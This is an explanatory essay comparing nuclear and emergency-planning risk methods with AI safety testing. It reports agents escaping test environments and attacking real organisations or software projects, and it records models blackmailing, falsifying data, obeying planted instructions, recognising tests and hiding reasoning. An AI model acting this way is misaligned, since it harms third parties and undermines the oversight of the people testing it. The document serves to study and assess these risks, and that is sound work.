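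The UK Government (2025) agreed in its response that planners shouldn't rely on a single reasonable worst case. Departments must now consider several varied scenarios, and the national assessment lists them separately where they need significantly different preparations. But the government still regards one severe, plausible scenario as the right benchmark for capabilities that can be used in many emergencies.

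It is also writing separate response plans for each way a disease can spread, starting with respiratory diseases and then covering those spread through food and water, blood and sex, touch, or carriers such as mosquitoes. This grouping makes sense because the route of infection largely determines which measures work. A stock of face masks, for example, may help against both influenza and a coronavirus, but not against diseases carried by mosquitoes.

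### Using a worst case during an emergency

A reasonable worst case can also mislead people once an emergency has begun. A 2010 review of the UK's response to swine flu recorded concern that people might mistake such a scenario for a prediction. Mark Sedwill, a former head of the civil service, told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the government was slow to act in early 2020 because it focused on how likely the worst case was and not enough on what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

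Researchers had found a similar problem in planning for radiation accidents. *Presenting Uncertain Information in Radiological Emergencies* describes workshops that French, Smith and colleagues ran on how scientists would advise ministers in the first hours of a release. The advisers tended to use a single reasonable worst case, taken from emergency planning. French and colleagues object that a planner prepares for something that may never happen, whereas an adviser in an emergency has to help ministers choose between actions. A worst case doesn't compare the results of evacuating people with those of keeping them indoors.

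Planning for the worst case can also miss some kinds of damage, because the release that gives a town the highest dose may not be the one that contaminates the most farmland. People who picture a scenario in detail tend to overestimate its probability.

French and colleagues recommend three to five scenarios: a likely case, a best case and one to three reasonable worst cases. *Uncertainty Handling during Nuclear Accidents* (French, Argyris and colleagues, 2017) describes how analysts could find them by listing several possible releases and weather patterns, combining the two lists in a table, and picking four or five combinations that span the range of outcomes. In one exercise, a front was due to arrive and turn the wind out to sea, so the damage depended heavily on when a second release occurred.

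Showing the advisers four scenarios widened their discussion at first, but they then went back to treating one as the reasonable worst case and based their advice on it. This suggests that supplying more scenarios may not by itself change how people decide.

The workshops also produced evidence in favour of severe scenarios. Most national exercises in the UK rehearse only design-basis accidents, but the workshops used larger ones. Participants realised that a town might run out of stable iodine, which protects the thyroid, and that it would be worth moving supplies there from the national stockpile. They might not have noticed this if they had practised only for a smaller release.

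### When one severe scenario covers the rest

Iodine tablets are a case where the worst-case method works. Enough tablets for a large release are also enough for a small one, provided that both expose people to radioactive iodine and that the tablets reach people in time. In general, a severe scenario covers a lesser one under two conditions:

- Both do their damage by the same mechanism and call on the same protections.
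- With those protections in place, the damage rises steadily with severity, or at least never falls.

Write x(z, r) for the damage done by an accident of severity z when the response is r, and b for the severity of the worst case. The assessor needs

x(z, r) ≤ x(b, r) for every z up to b

with the same r on both sides. The response to a large break was automatic pumps at full flow. If those pumps had also run at full flow at Three Mile Island, the smaller leak would have been harmless, as the designers expected. But the operators changed r, and the calculation for the large break no longer applied.

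The second condition can fail without any human error. Suppose the hose at the waterworks has a valve that shuts automatically when chlorine flows through it faster than 100 kilograms a minute. If a lorry tears the hose off, chlorine escapes at 300 kilograms a minute, the valve shuts within 5 seconds, and 25 kilograms are lost. If the hose merely splits and leaks 50 kilograms a minute, the valve stays open. If nobody notices for 40 minutes, 2 tonnes escape, 80 times as much as from the torn hose.

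An assessor can look for such cases by working through a few small accidents and asking, for each protection, what triggers it, who could switch it off, and what that person's instruments would show. Babcock & Wilcox could have done this by simulating a leak at the top of the pressuriser on its training simulator, as long as the simulator correctly showed the water level rising.

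## AI tests based on incidents and AI tests built as worst cases

Testers of AI systems also use simulators and can run only a few of the scenarios they can think of. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research had three days to look for deception in a near-final version of the model before its release in September 2026, and it used six simulated settings. Some testers rebuild past incidents, and others invent severe situations.

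### What a test scenario consists of

Many of these tests concern agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. A scenario for an agent has five main parts: a task, tools, permissions, pressures and a definition of harm. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI systems, ran a hacking test that went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) and a separate account from OpenAI describe how AISI had set it up:

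| Part | AISI's test of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Task | Break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data |
| Tools | A virtual machine with open internet access, for downloading software |
| Permissions | Attack the simulated network but not several named systems; nothing about how to use the internet |
| Pressures | A very hard task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible within the rules |
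| Harm | Any action beyond the scope of the test |

AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure the most that these systems could do.

Testers can make each part milder or more severe. Three versions of each of the first four parts already give 81 scenarios, and each needs many runs, because an AI system may act differently each time it gets the same task.

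Test results also depend on how the tester defines harm. A week before AISI discovered the problem, it had reported that every AI system it tested for hacking ability tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted as cheating any out-of-scope or prohibited action that served the task, and by that definition GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. A tester who counted only attacks on real organisations would probably have reported a far lower figure for the same runs.

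### What an incident record has to contain

As with reactors, a tester who starts from a real incident doesn't have to show that the scenario is credible. But the tester can rebuild the incident only if someone recorded the task, tools, permissions and pressures involved.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), combines a complaint that Astra cites too little earlier mathematics with warnings about its hacking abilities. The AI-generated summary mentions no task, permissions or victim. An entry like this may alert a tester to a concern, but it has too little detail to build a test from, just as a newspaper headline would have too little for a precursor analysis at the NRC.

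AISI's report on its own incident is far more useful because it gives the number of runs, the AI systems involved, the settings and the faults in the prompts. But AISI chose to investigate and publish, and another organisation might not have. This is an argument for compulsory reporting, which gave the NRC most of its material on precursors. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commit to reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

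A reporting duty for AI would have to cover near misses as well as actual harm. AISI found no real-world harm from its incident, so a rule limited to injuries and damage would have excluded one of the best-documented cases of the year.

### Agents that left the test

The most relevant incidents happened during tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists several. In July, agents escaped one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude systems had entered the computers of three organisations after a misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet.

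AISI noticed its own problem on 28 July, when its security team detected unusual data leaving a test machine. It had tested seven AI systems in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five systems took no such actions in their combined 44 runs. By the rule of three, their combined rate could still be as high as 7%, and the rate for any one of them could be higher.

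In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. A replay with the same reviewer would show no damage, just as a replay of the Davis-Besse incident at 9% power would show none. AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The obvious change for an assessor is to assume that the reviewer is busy and approves the code.

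AISI had let agents use the open internet since earlier generations of AI systems, when it judged the risk acceptable, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Its own findings on cheating and the Hugging Face breach were both public by then, but they were only days or weeks old. Nobody could fairly expect an institute to redesign its tests in that time, which was much shorter than the 18 months Babcock & Wilcox had.

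### Turning the incidents into tests

OpenAI and AISI have since built tests based on these incidents. Very hard problems from ExploitGym, an academic collection of hacking exercises, were central to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

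Another OpenAI test covers unwanted contact between agents, which also occurred in the Hugging Face incident. The agent gets a browsing task and can reach a simulated message board that contains instructions to misbehave. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions.

OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to imitate the planted-answer test, although it penalises cheating during training in general. It also warns that the test covers only two planted services and unusually hard problems, so a score of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit.

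That caution seems right, because the improvement was much smaller in more ordinary settings. In simulated office work, with the instructions that users' agents normally receive, the rate of unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases fell from 8.0% for Sol to 3.0% for Astra. Perhaps the training dealt best with failures OpenAI already knew about. Or perhaps the tests make any newer system look better than it is, because testers designed them around what older ones got wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this second effect in another of its tests, a set of prompts meant to get round safety rules, which it had aimed at earlier systems. As a safeguard, it took half of those prompts from a program it hadn't used to produce training material. Anyone who turns an incident into a test could do something similar by keeping a few variants out of training.

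### Replaying ordinary work

An incident record contains only the occasions when something went wrong. To learn how often that happens, testers can replay ordinary work instead. OpenAI did this with 54,218 past tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its programming agent:

1. Keep the earlier conversation and files as they were.
2. Let the new AI system produce the final turn again.
3. Have another AI system simulate the responses of any tools.
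4. Have a monitoring program grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, equal to 0.063% of tasks (about one in 1,600), compared with 73 for Sol. At grades 1 and 2, which include exaggerated claims of success, Astra's rate was 13.62%, or about one task in seven. Astra's rate of misbehavior therefore depends on which grades count as harm.

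OpenAI's replay comes closest to what a probabilistic risk assessment needs, because it gives a rate of serious flags for work that people really do. At that rate, 0.063%, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. The replay is weaker evidence about disasters. Neither system received a grade 4, which would mean that an action was part of a broader harmful plan, but 54,218 tasks without a grade 4 only rule out rates above about one in 18,000. Replaying the last turn of a conversation would probably also miss behaviour that builds up over a long run, and the events at AISI unfolded over four days.

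Old tasks also become less representative of current use as people give more capable agents harder work and wider permissions.

### When last year's incident is too mild

The most serious objection to incident-based tests is that AI systems' abilities change within months. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no AI system released in 2026 would get through. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 attempts.

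Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts its median time at 15.4 hours and its median cost at $168. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved every run it completed, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Sol, one of the two systems that misbehaved in AISI's July test, failed every time. An assessor who used Sol's behaviour in July to decide how well to defend a network would have been relying on outdated evidence by September.

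The result was partly due to how the test was set up. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

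Supporters of incident-based tests can reply that a tester can rerun an old scenario with each new AI system, as an assessor does when a plant has changed, to see whether a known failure has become more or less common. But this can't show a new kind of failure that only a more capable system could produce. AISI itself says that past incidents are valuable for assessing behaviour, but calls the detection of novel failures "an urgent and open technical question".

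### What an invented scenario can add

In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, researchers gave 16 AI systems from several developers control of the email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the system read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately removed milder options. They knew of no such case in real use, so they could not have based the test on a past incident.

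OpenAI's 2025 study of open-weight systems, which anyone can download and modify, is closer to a bounding scenario. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make a copy of it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The altered copy still performed below o3, an earlier system that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. If skilled engineers with plenty of computing power can't get past a limit, less capable attackers probably can't either. But this holds only for the methods available in 2025. A developer can't recall a system that people have already downloaded, so someone may cross the limit later with a better method.

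An invented scenario also lets the tester change one part and keep the rest the same. AISI drew on recent incidents to build a simulation in which an agent faces a difficult hacking task, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other AI systems simulate every tool and website, so the agent can't reach anything real. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI made it clearer that the internet was out of bounds, the number fell to 2 of 500.

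One instruction therefore reduced the rate by a factor of 30. The July incident could not have shown this, because there was no second group of runs with a clearer prompt. This reduction is probably the most useful result in the set for anyone running a similar test, since a clearer instruction is easy to add. The instruction is not a complete defence, because a rate of 2 in 500 would still mean 40 attacks in 10,000 runs.

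In AISI's later results, reported by Help Net Security, the rate was 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The rate for Astra is more than twice the one in OpenAI's system card, so the comparisons within each set of results are more trustworthy than either rate. AISI's results also conflict with OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra behaved much better than Sol, so which of the two is safer seems to depend on the scenario.

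### Would it happen in ordinary use?

Critics think that elaborate scenarios reveal more about the people who write them than about the AI systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the AI's developers didn't intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers read human traits into the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. The paper recommends that AI researchers avoid the same mistakes. This criticism comes from inside the field, since Summerfield and colleagues work at AISI.

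The comparison is fair to any study that rests on a few striking transcripts. Later tests have partly answered it by reporting rates and adding comparison groups. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems and counted how often it falsified data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and never in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times as well, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification at all:

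(1 − 0.0017)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84

Measuring how often an AI misbehaves doesn't solve the problem of contrived settings. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked the user for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. A human supervisor would presumably have refused. The rate therefore applies to an agent working without a supervisor, which is realistic for some overnight jobs but not for most office work.

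Testers reply that they are looking for what could happen and don't claim to measure how often it does. OpenAI says the results of its planted-answer test describe behaviour without its usual safeguards against hacking. The incidents of 2026 also support the testers. In AISI's July test, agents deceived without being prompted to, in a way that AISI says had been largely theoretical until recently. But the conditions were unusual, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The incidents therefore make invented scenarios more credible as warnings, but they don't show that the percentages from those scenarios predict what ordinary users will experience.

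### AI systems that recognise a test

An AI system may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Testers look for signs of such detection in its written reasoning. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning, compared with 6.5% when it called the situation a test.

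Let q be the share of runs in which the system recognises the test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and r₂ its rate in the others. The tester measures

m = q r₁ + (1 − q) r₂

Suppose that m is 0.1% and that the system always behaves well when it recognises a test, so r₁ is zero. If it recognises half of the tests, r₂ is 0.2%, and the error hardly matters. If it recognises 99% of them, r₂ is 10%.

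A tester can try to exclude runs in which the AI seems to have recognised the test. In OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either system showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also asked another AI system to pick the real record from pairs of real and replayed ones, and it picked the replay 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%, so these replays were fairly convincing.

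This only addresses recognition that appears in the written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way, because there was so much recognition and so little time.

A test result can also look too alarming if the model recognises that it is being tested. In AISI's simulation, Astra's reasoning often considered that the setting might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when nothing real is at stake, the 12% figure is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real setting. AISI accepts this, and was running further experiments on it when Astra was released. But it points out that in earlier security incidents, other developers' systems had wrongly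 described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted. An agent that attacks only what it believes to be a simulation could therefore attack a real system by mistake.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Reactor engineers may disagree about which pipe will break, but they broadly agree on how to calculate what then happens to the fuel. AI has no such agreed hazard model. A test measures how often an agent takes some action in a simulation, and there is no accepted way to estimate from that rate how many people would be harmed.

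An invented calculation shows what is missing. Take AISI's 12%, and suppose that filters stop 99% of attacks and human reviewers catch nine-tenths of the rest. Then one run in about 8,300 would end in a successful attack:

0.12 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00012

If reviewers catch only half of the attacks, about one run in 1,700 ends in a successful attack. Both safeguards could also fail together, because an agent skilled at deceiving reviewers may also be good at getting past filters. Even knowing how many attacks succeed, the assessor would not know how much damage each one does.

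Researchers disagree about whether reactor methods can fill this gap. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They suspect that fault trees and event trees are too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, which involve economic and political factors as well as technical ones, and they recommend combining several techniques. Touzet and colleagues are more willing to adapt the trees, but they acknowledge that developers have no blueprint of an AI system's internal logic. Without one, analysts cannot yet list the parts of an AI system whose failure would lead it to attack someone, the way they can list the valves in a cooling circuit.

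AI systems also differ from pipes because they may respond to signs of a test, and their developers may then use the results to train the next version. The test can even cause the accident, as it did at AISI. Nuclear power offers a precedent for this last problem, since the engineer with the candle at Browns Ferry was also carrying out a test.

### Fixed severe cases alongside probabilities

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and concluded that all five combine two kinds of requirement. For unacceptable events, the operator must guarantee a safe result in specified severe cases. For everything else, analysts estimate probabilities. Touzet and colleagues recommend the same combination for advanced AI. A comparison of five industries that the researchers picked themselves can't prove that the combination made those industries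 safer, but the combination does match the NRC's practice of using risk assessments alongside design-basis accidents.

Touzet and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments from 2025, explicitly calls on developers to model systemic risks, meaning risks on the scale of a whole society. Developers who sign it agree to write scenarios for each such risk they identify, but the code largely leaves the number and detail of these scenarios to them. It sets no fixed case for every developer, as reactor licensing does with the largest pipe break. Developers can therefore fit the scenarios to their own systems, but regulators will find it hard to compare the results.

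It is hard to guarantee an AI system's safety by testing fixed cases. Because nobody can predict such a system's behaviour from its design, Touzet and colleagues want research into systems that engineers could prove safe. Until those exist, it is easier to give guarantees about an AI system's surroundings than about the system itself. An engineer can assume that the agent will try to reach outside systems, as a designer assumes that a pipe will break, and then check whether the network blocks it. AISI drew a similar lesson from what happened in July. It writes in its report that good containment shouldn't depend on an agent choosing not to test its boundaries, and it now requires staff to justify any internet access.

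Containment also has to improve as agents do. In an April 2026 test, AISI put an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from other systems, and took some initial measures to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

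## Automated search for the conditions in which AI systems fail

People wrote most of those test scenarios by hand. A tester can also let an algorithm choose them, much as reactor engineers search for the pipe break that makes the fuel hottest. She decides which inputs to vary, such as the wording of a task, an agent's permissions or the movements of other cars in a simulation. She then defines a damage score, such as the speed of a collision or a grade for how harmful an answer is. The algorithm runs some scenarios and uses their scores to choose the next ones.

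### The worst failure or the likeliest

The tester also has to decide what the algorithm should look for. Write p(s) for the probability of scenario s, x(s) for its damage score and L for the lowest score that counts as a failure:

- worst failure: maximise x(s)
- likeliest failure: maximise p(s), subject to x(s) ≥ L

The second goal is the same as in a bank's reverse stress test. Suppose an invented driverless car collides with someone in only three scenarios:

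| Scenario | Chance per trip | Speed of impact |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps off the kerb without looking | 1 in 100,000 | 15 km/h |
| A cyclist runs a red light at dusk | 1 in 2 million | 30 km/h |
| A child runs out from behind a van while a sensor is failing | 1 in 500 million | 50 km/h |

A search for the worst failure finds the collision with the child, while a search for the most likely failure finds the collision with the pedestrian. A fleet that makes 10 million trips a year would hit a pedestrian in this way about 100 times a year, and a child once every 50 years. If the tester counts only impacts above 25 km/h as failures, the most likely failure is hitting the cyclist.

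Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely failure because a search can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. But once their method has found a failure, it looks only for more likely ones and ignores severity. If any collision counts as a failure, it may return one that scratches a bumper and miss a slightly less likely fatal crash.

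### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

Testers of driverless cars have replayed past crashes, searched for failures and estimated probabilities. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area near Phoenix where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software in simulation.

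In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had created the danger, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to react, avoiding 82% of those crashes and making another 10% less severe. The remaining 8% ended much as before, with another vehicle hitting the car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) adds that 20 of the simulations involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and in all of them the software avoided the crash or made it less severe.

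The perfect score in the first group is less impressive than it sounds because some of the original drivers had sped or run red lights, and a program that obeys traffic rules avoids those crashes almost by definition. Replaying human crashes also can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated fleet might have different crashes from human drivers. They ran only one version of each simulation, without varying uncertain details of the original crash. They also warn that judging the system by so few crashes would risk fitting its design to them.

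Waymo therefore also used a much larger collection. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, which the company chose mainly by analysing its driving data and systematically listing relevant situations. To check for gaps, its engineers reviewed cases in which a test driver had taken control and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have crashed. However, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) concluded that neither simulation nor real driving alone could show that a system was ready.

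### Searching for a likely collision

In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm generates the scenarios. Lee and colleagues used it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles an hour:

1. At each moment, the algorithm chooses how every pedestrian speeds up, slows down or turns, and how badly the car's sensors misjudge the pedestrian's position and speed.
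2. It loses points for unusual choices. Their size is the Mahalanobis distance, which Breuer and colleagues used to judge how plausible a financial scenario was.
3. If the run ends without a collision, it loses at least 10,000 points, and more if the car was far from the pedestrian.
4. Over many runs, it learns by trial and error to cause collisions with as few unusual choices as possible.

Lee and colleagues' version adds up the logarithms of the probabilities:

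maximise log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T, subject to a failure at time T

The sum is highest when the product p₁p₂…p_T is highest, so the algorithm finds the likeliest chain of events that ends in failure.

Koren and colleagues tried three starting positions. In one, the pedestrian walked into the road at a normal pace and the car hit him, because its driving program ignored people until they had left the kerb. The remedy was to make the program take account of people beyond the kerb too. In the other two, a pedestrian moved towards the car, so the collision was the pedestrian's fault and didn't show the designer what to improve. The driving program was deliberately simple and the group didn't claim it was safe, so the study is evidence about the search rather than about real cars.

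Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same few types. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider variety of failures. Lee and colleagues instead suggest running two systems side by side and looking for scenarios in which only the new one fails. This excludes crashes that no system could avoid, but it also misses any weakness that both systems share.

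### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used a search to estimate how often a car will crash, which a list of likely crashes doesn't show. They trained the simulated vehicles around the car to make a dangerous move at selected moments and otherwise to drive as people do in recorded traffic. To speed up training, they discarded the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3% of the data in one example.

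This traffic causes far too many crashes, so each crash has to count for less:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ Iᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and Iᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. P(xᵢ) is the probability of run i's events in normal traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test. If drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters on the road but once in 10 in the test, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

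On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of these runs, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from these runs matched the rate in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 runs on average to estimate the rate to within 30%, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. They then drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer fed it virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each track.

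The weights are only as accurate as the recordings of normal traffic used to estimate P. The test traffic must also have some chance of making every move that could cause a crash, because weighting can't account for a crash that never occurs in the test. The group mainly varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the rate doesn't cover failures such as a camera blinded by heavy rain.

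More recent work tries to make the generated crashes realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program that generates scenarios from patterns in real crashes. Drivers in those crashes usually notice the danger and brake harder as the collision approaches. In the developers' own comparison, CrashSim reproduces this braking, while in scenarios from two rival programs the other vehicle mostly keeps accelerating into the conflict. A car might cope badly with a driver who never brakes but well with one who does, so the choice of program could change which weaknesses a tester finds.

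### Automated auditors for language models

Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, have no equivalent of a road map or a speed limit to restrict the test scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a free tool that automates much of the work of testing these models. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation and the behaviour to look for. An AI system called the auditor then plays the user, invents documents and tools, and adapts to what the tested system does. It can rewind the conversation and try something else. Another AI system, the judge, grades the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as whether the tested system deceived the user.

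Anthropic tried 111 instructions on 14 AI systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied as the safest, though newer systems have since replaced both. Anthropic cautions that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the instructions aren't designed to provoke the behaviour a given scale measures.

The tool is more informative when a researcher changes one feature of a scenario and keeps the rest the same. Anthropic did this to study whistleblowing, in which an AI agent at a fictional company finds signs of wrongdoing and reports them without being asked. Anthropic considers such reporting inappropriate for current systems, which often misunderstand what they see and could leak private information.

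| Feature | Effect on whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| The agent pursues a goal independently instead of assisting a user | Much more frequent |
| The company's leaders are not involved in the wrongdoing | Less frequent; agents preferred to raise the matter internally |
| Someone remarks that the regulator must not find out | A measurable increase for only two of the systems |
| The suspicious activity is explicitly harmless | Less frequent, but it still happened |

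In one harmless case, the company was secretly dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic thinks some agents reported such cases because they were acting out a story in which a secret has to be exposed. The first row is probably the most practical result for a company that uses agents, because the company can decide how independently an agent works. It can also add a clearer instruction, like the one AISI tested.

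Four features with two versions each give only 16 combinations, so a tester could run them all to see how the features interact. Finding the features is harder. Anthropic's researchers identified these four by reading transcripts. They found that AI systems were good at varying a scenario but poor at inventing one, so a person still had to suggest what to vary, as with the reactor pump that nobody thought to switch off.

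### One failure in a million

Suppose an AI system fails once in a million queries. The chance that a tester sees no failure in 10,000 tests is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 99%

If users then send a billion queries, the expected number of failures is 1,000. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI's large replay of Codex tasks put an upper limit on the rate of the gravest misbehaviour, but that limit would still allow about 55,000 cases in a billion tasks.

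Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures before they appear. They rely on the fact that an AI system can answer the same query differently each time. A query that produced a safe answer in the test may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one, and that chance contains information that a single answer doesn't. Their method works as follows:

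1. Collect a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, that resembles what users will send.
2. Estimate each query's chance p of producing the harmful behaviour, either by asking it many times or from the probabilities the AI system assigns to a particular harmful output.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest chances.
4. Measure how quickly the highest chance rises as the number of queries grows.
5. Extend that trend to the number of queries expected in use.

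To see how the trend works, write p as 10⁻ᵏ, so that k is 3 for a chance of 1 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has k = 4 and the riskiest in 1,000 has k = 3. The factor is 0.75, which gives

| Number of queries | k | Highest expected chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
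| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2% |

The assumption comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events.

The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no query is very risky. For n queries it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 10,000 queries has a chance of only 0.03%, the result is about 95%.

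### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how likely the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to elicit that information. Their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true chance 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

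A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that close can be enough for a developer to know whether to expect one failure or a thousand. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts outside that margin must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific output or keyword, which is quick to calculate, but producing that text isn't the same as giving useful instructions. In a smaller test with complete answers, the group correctly predicted 75% of the time whether more than half of the answers to the riskiest query would contain the keyword.

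They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether an AI system would seek power or resist being shut down. On these questions, the predicted chance was off by an average of 5 percentage points, but a choice between two written answers may be weak evidence of what an agent would do.

The group's forecasts covered at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. The group expects the trend to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked a millionfold increase, from 1,000 to a billion. The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and users find new uses for a system. It can miss failures that have a special trigger. If a system always fails on one query in a million and behaves perfectly on all the others, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no sign of the failure.

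### Can another AI system keep the score?

An automated search depends heavily on its score, and the AI judges that assign it make mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, and that the judge flags 9 of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags about 109 transcripts, only 9 of which are real cases. An algorithm that looks for the highest score may add to the false positives by finding situations that the judge gets wrong.

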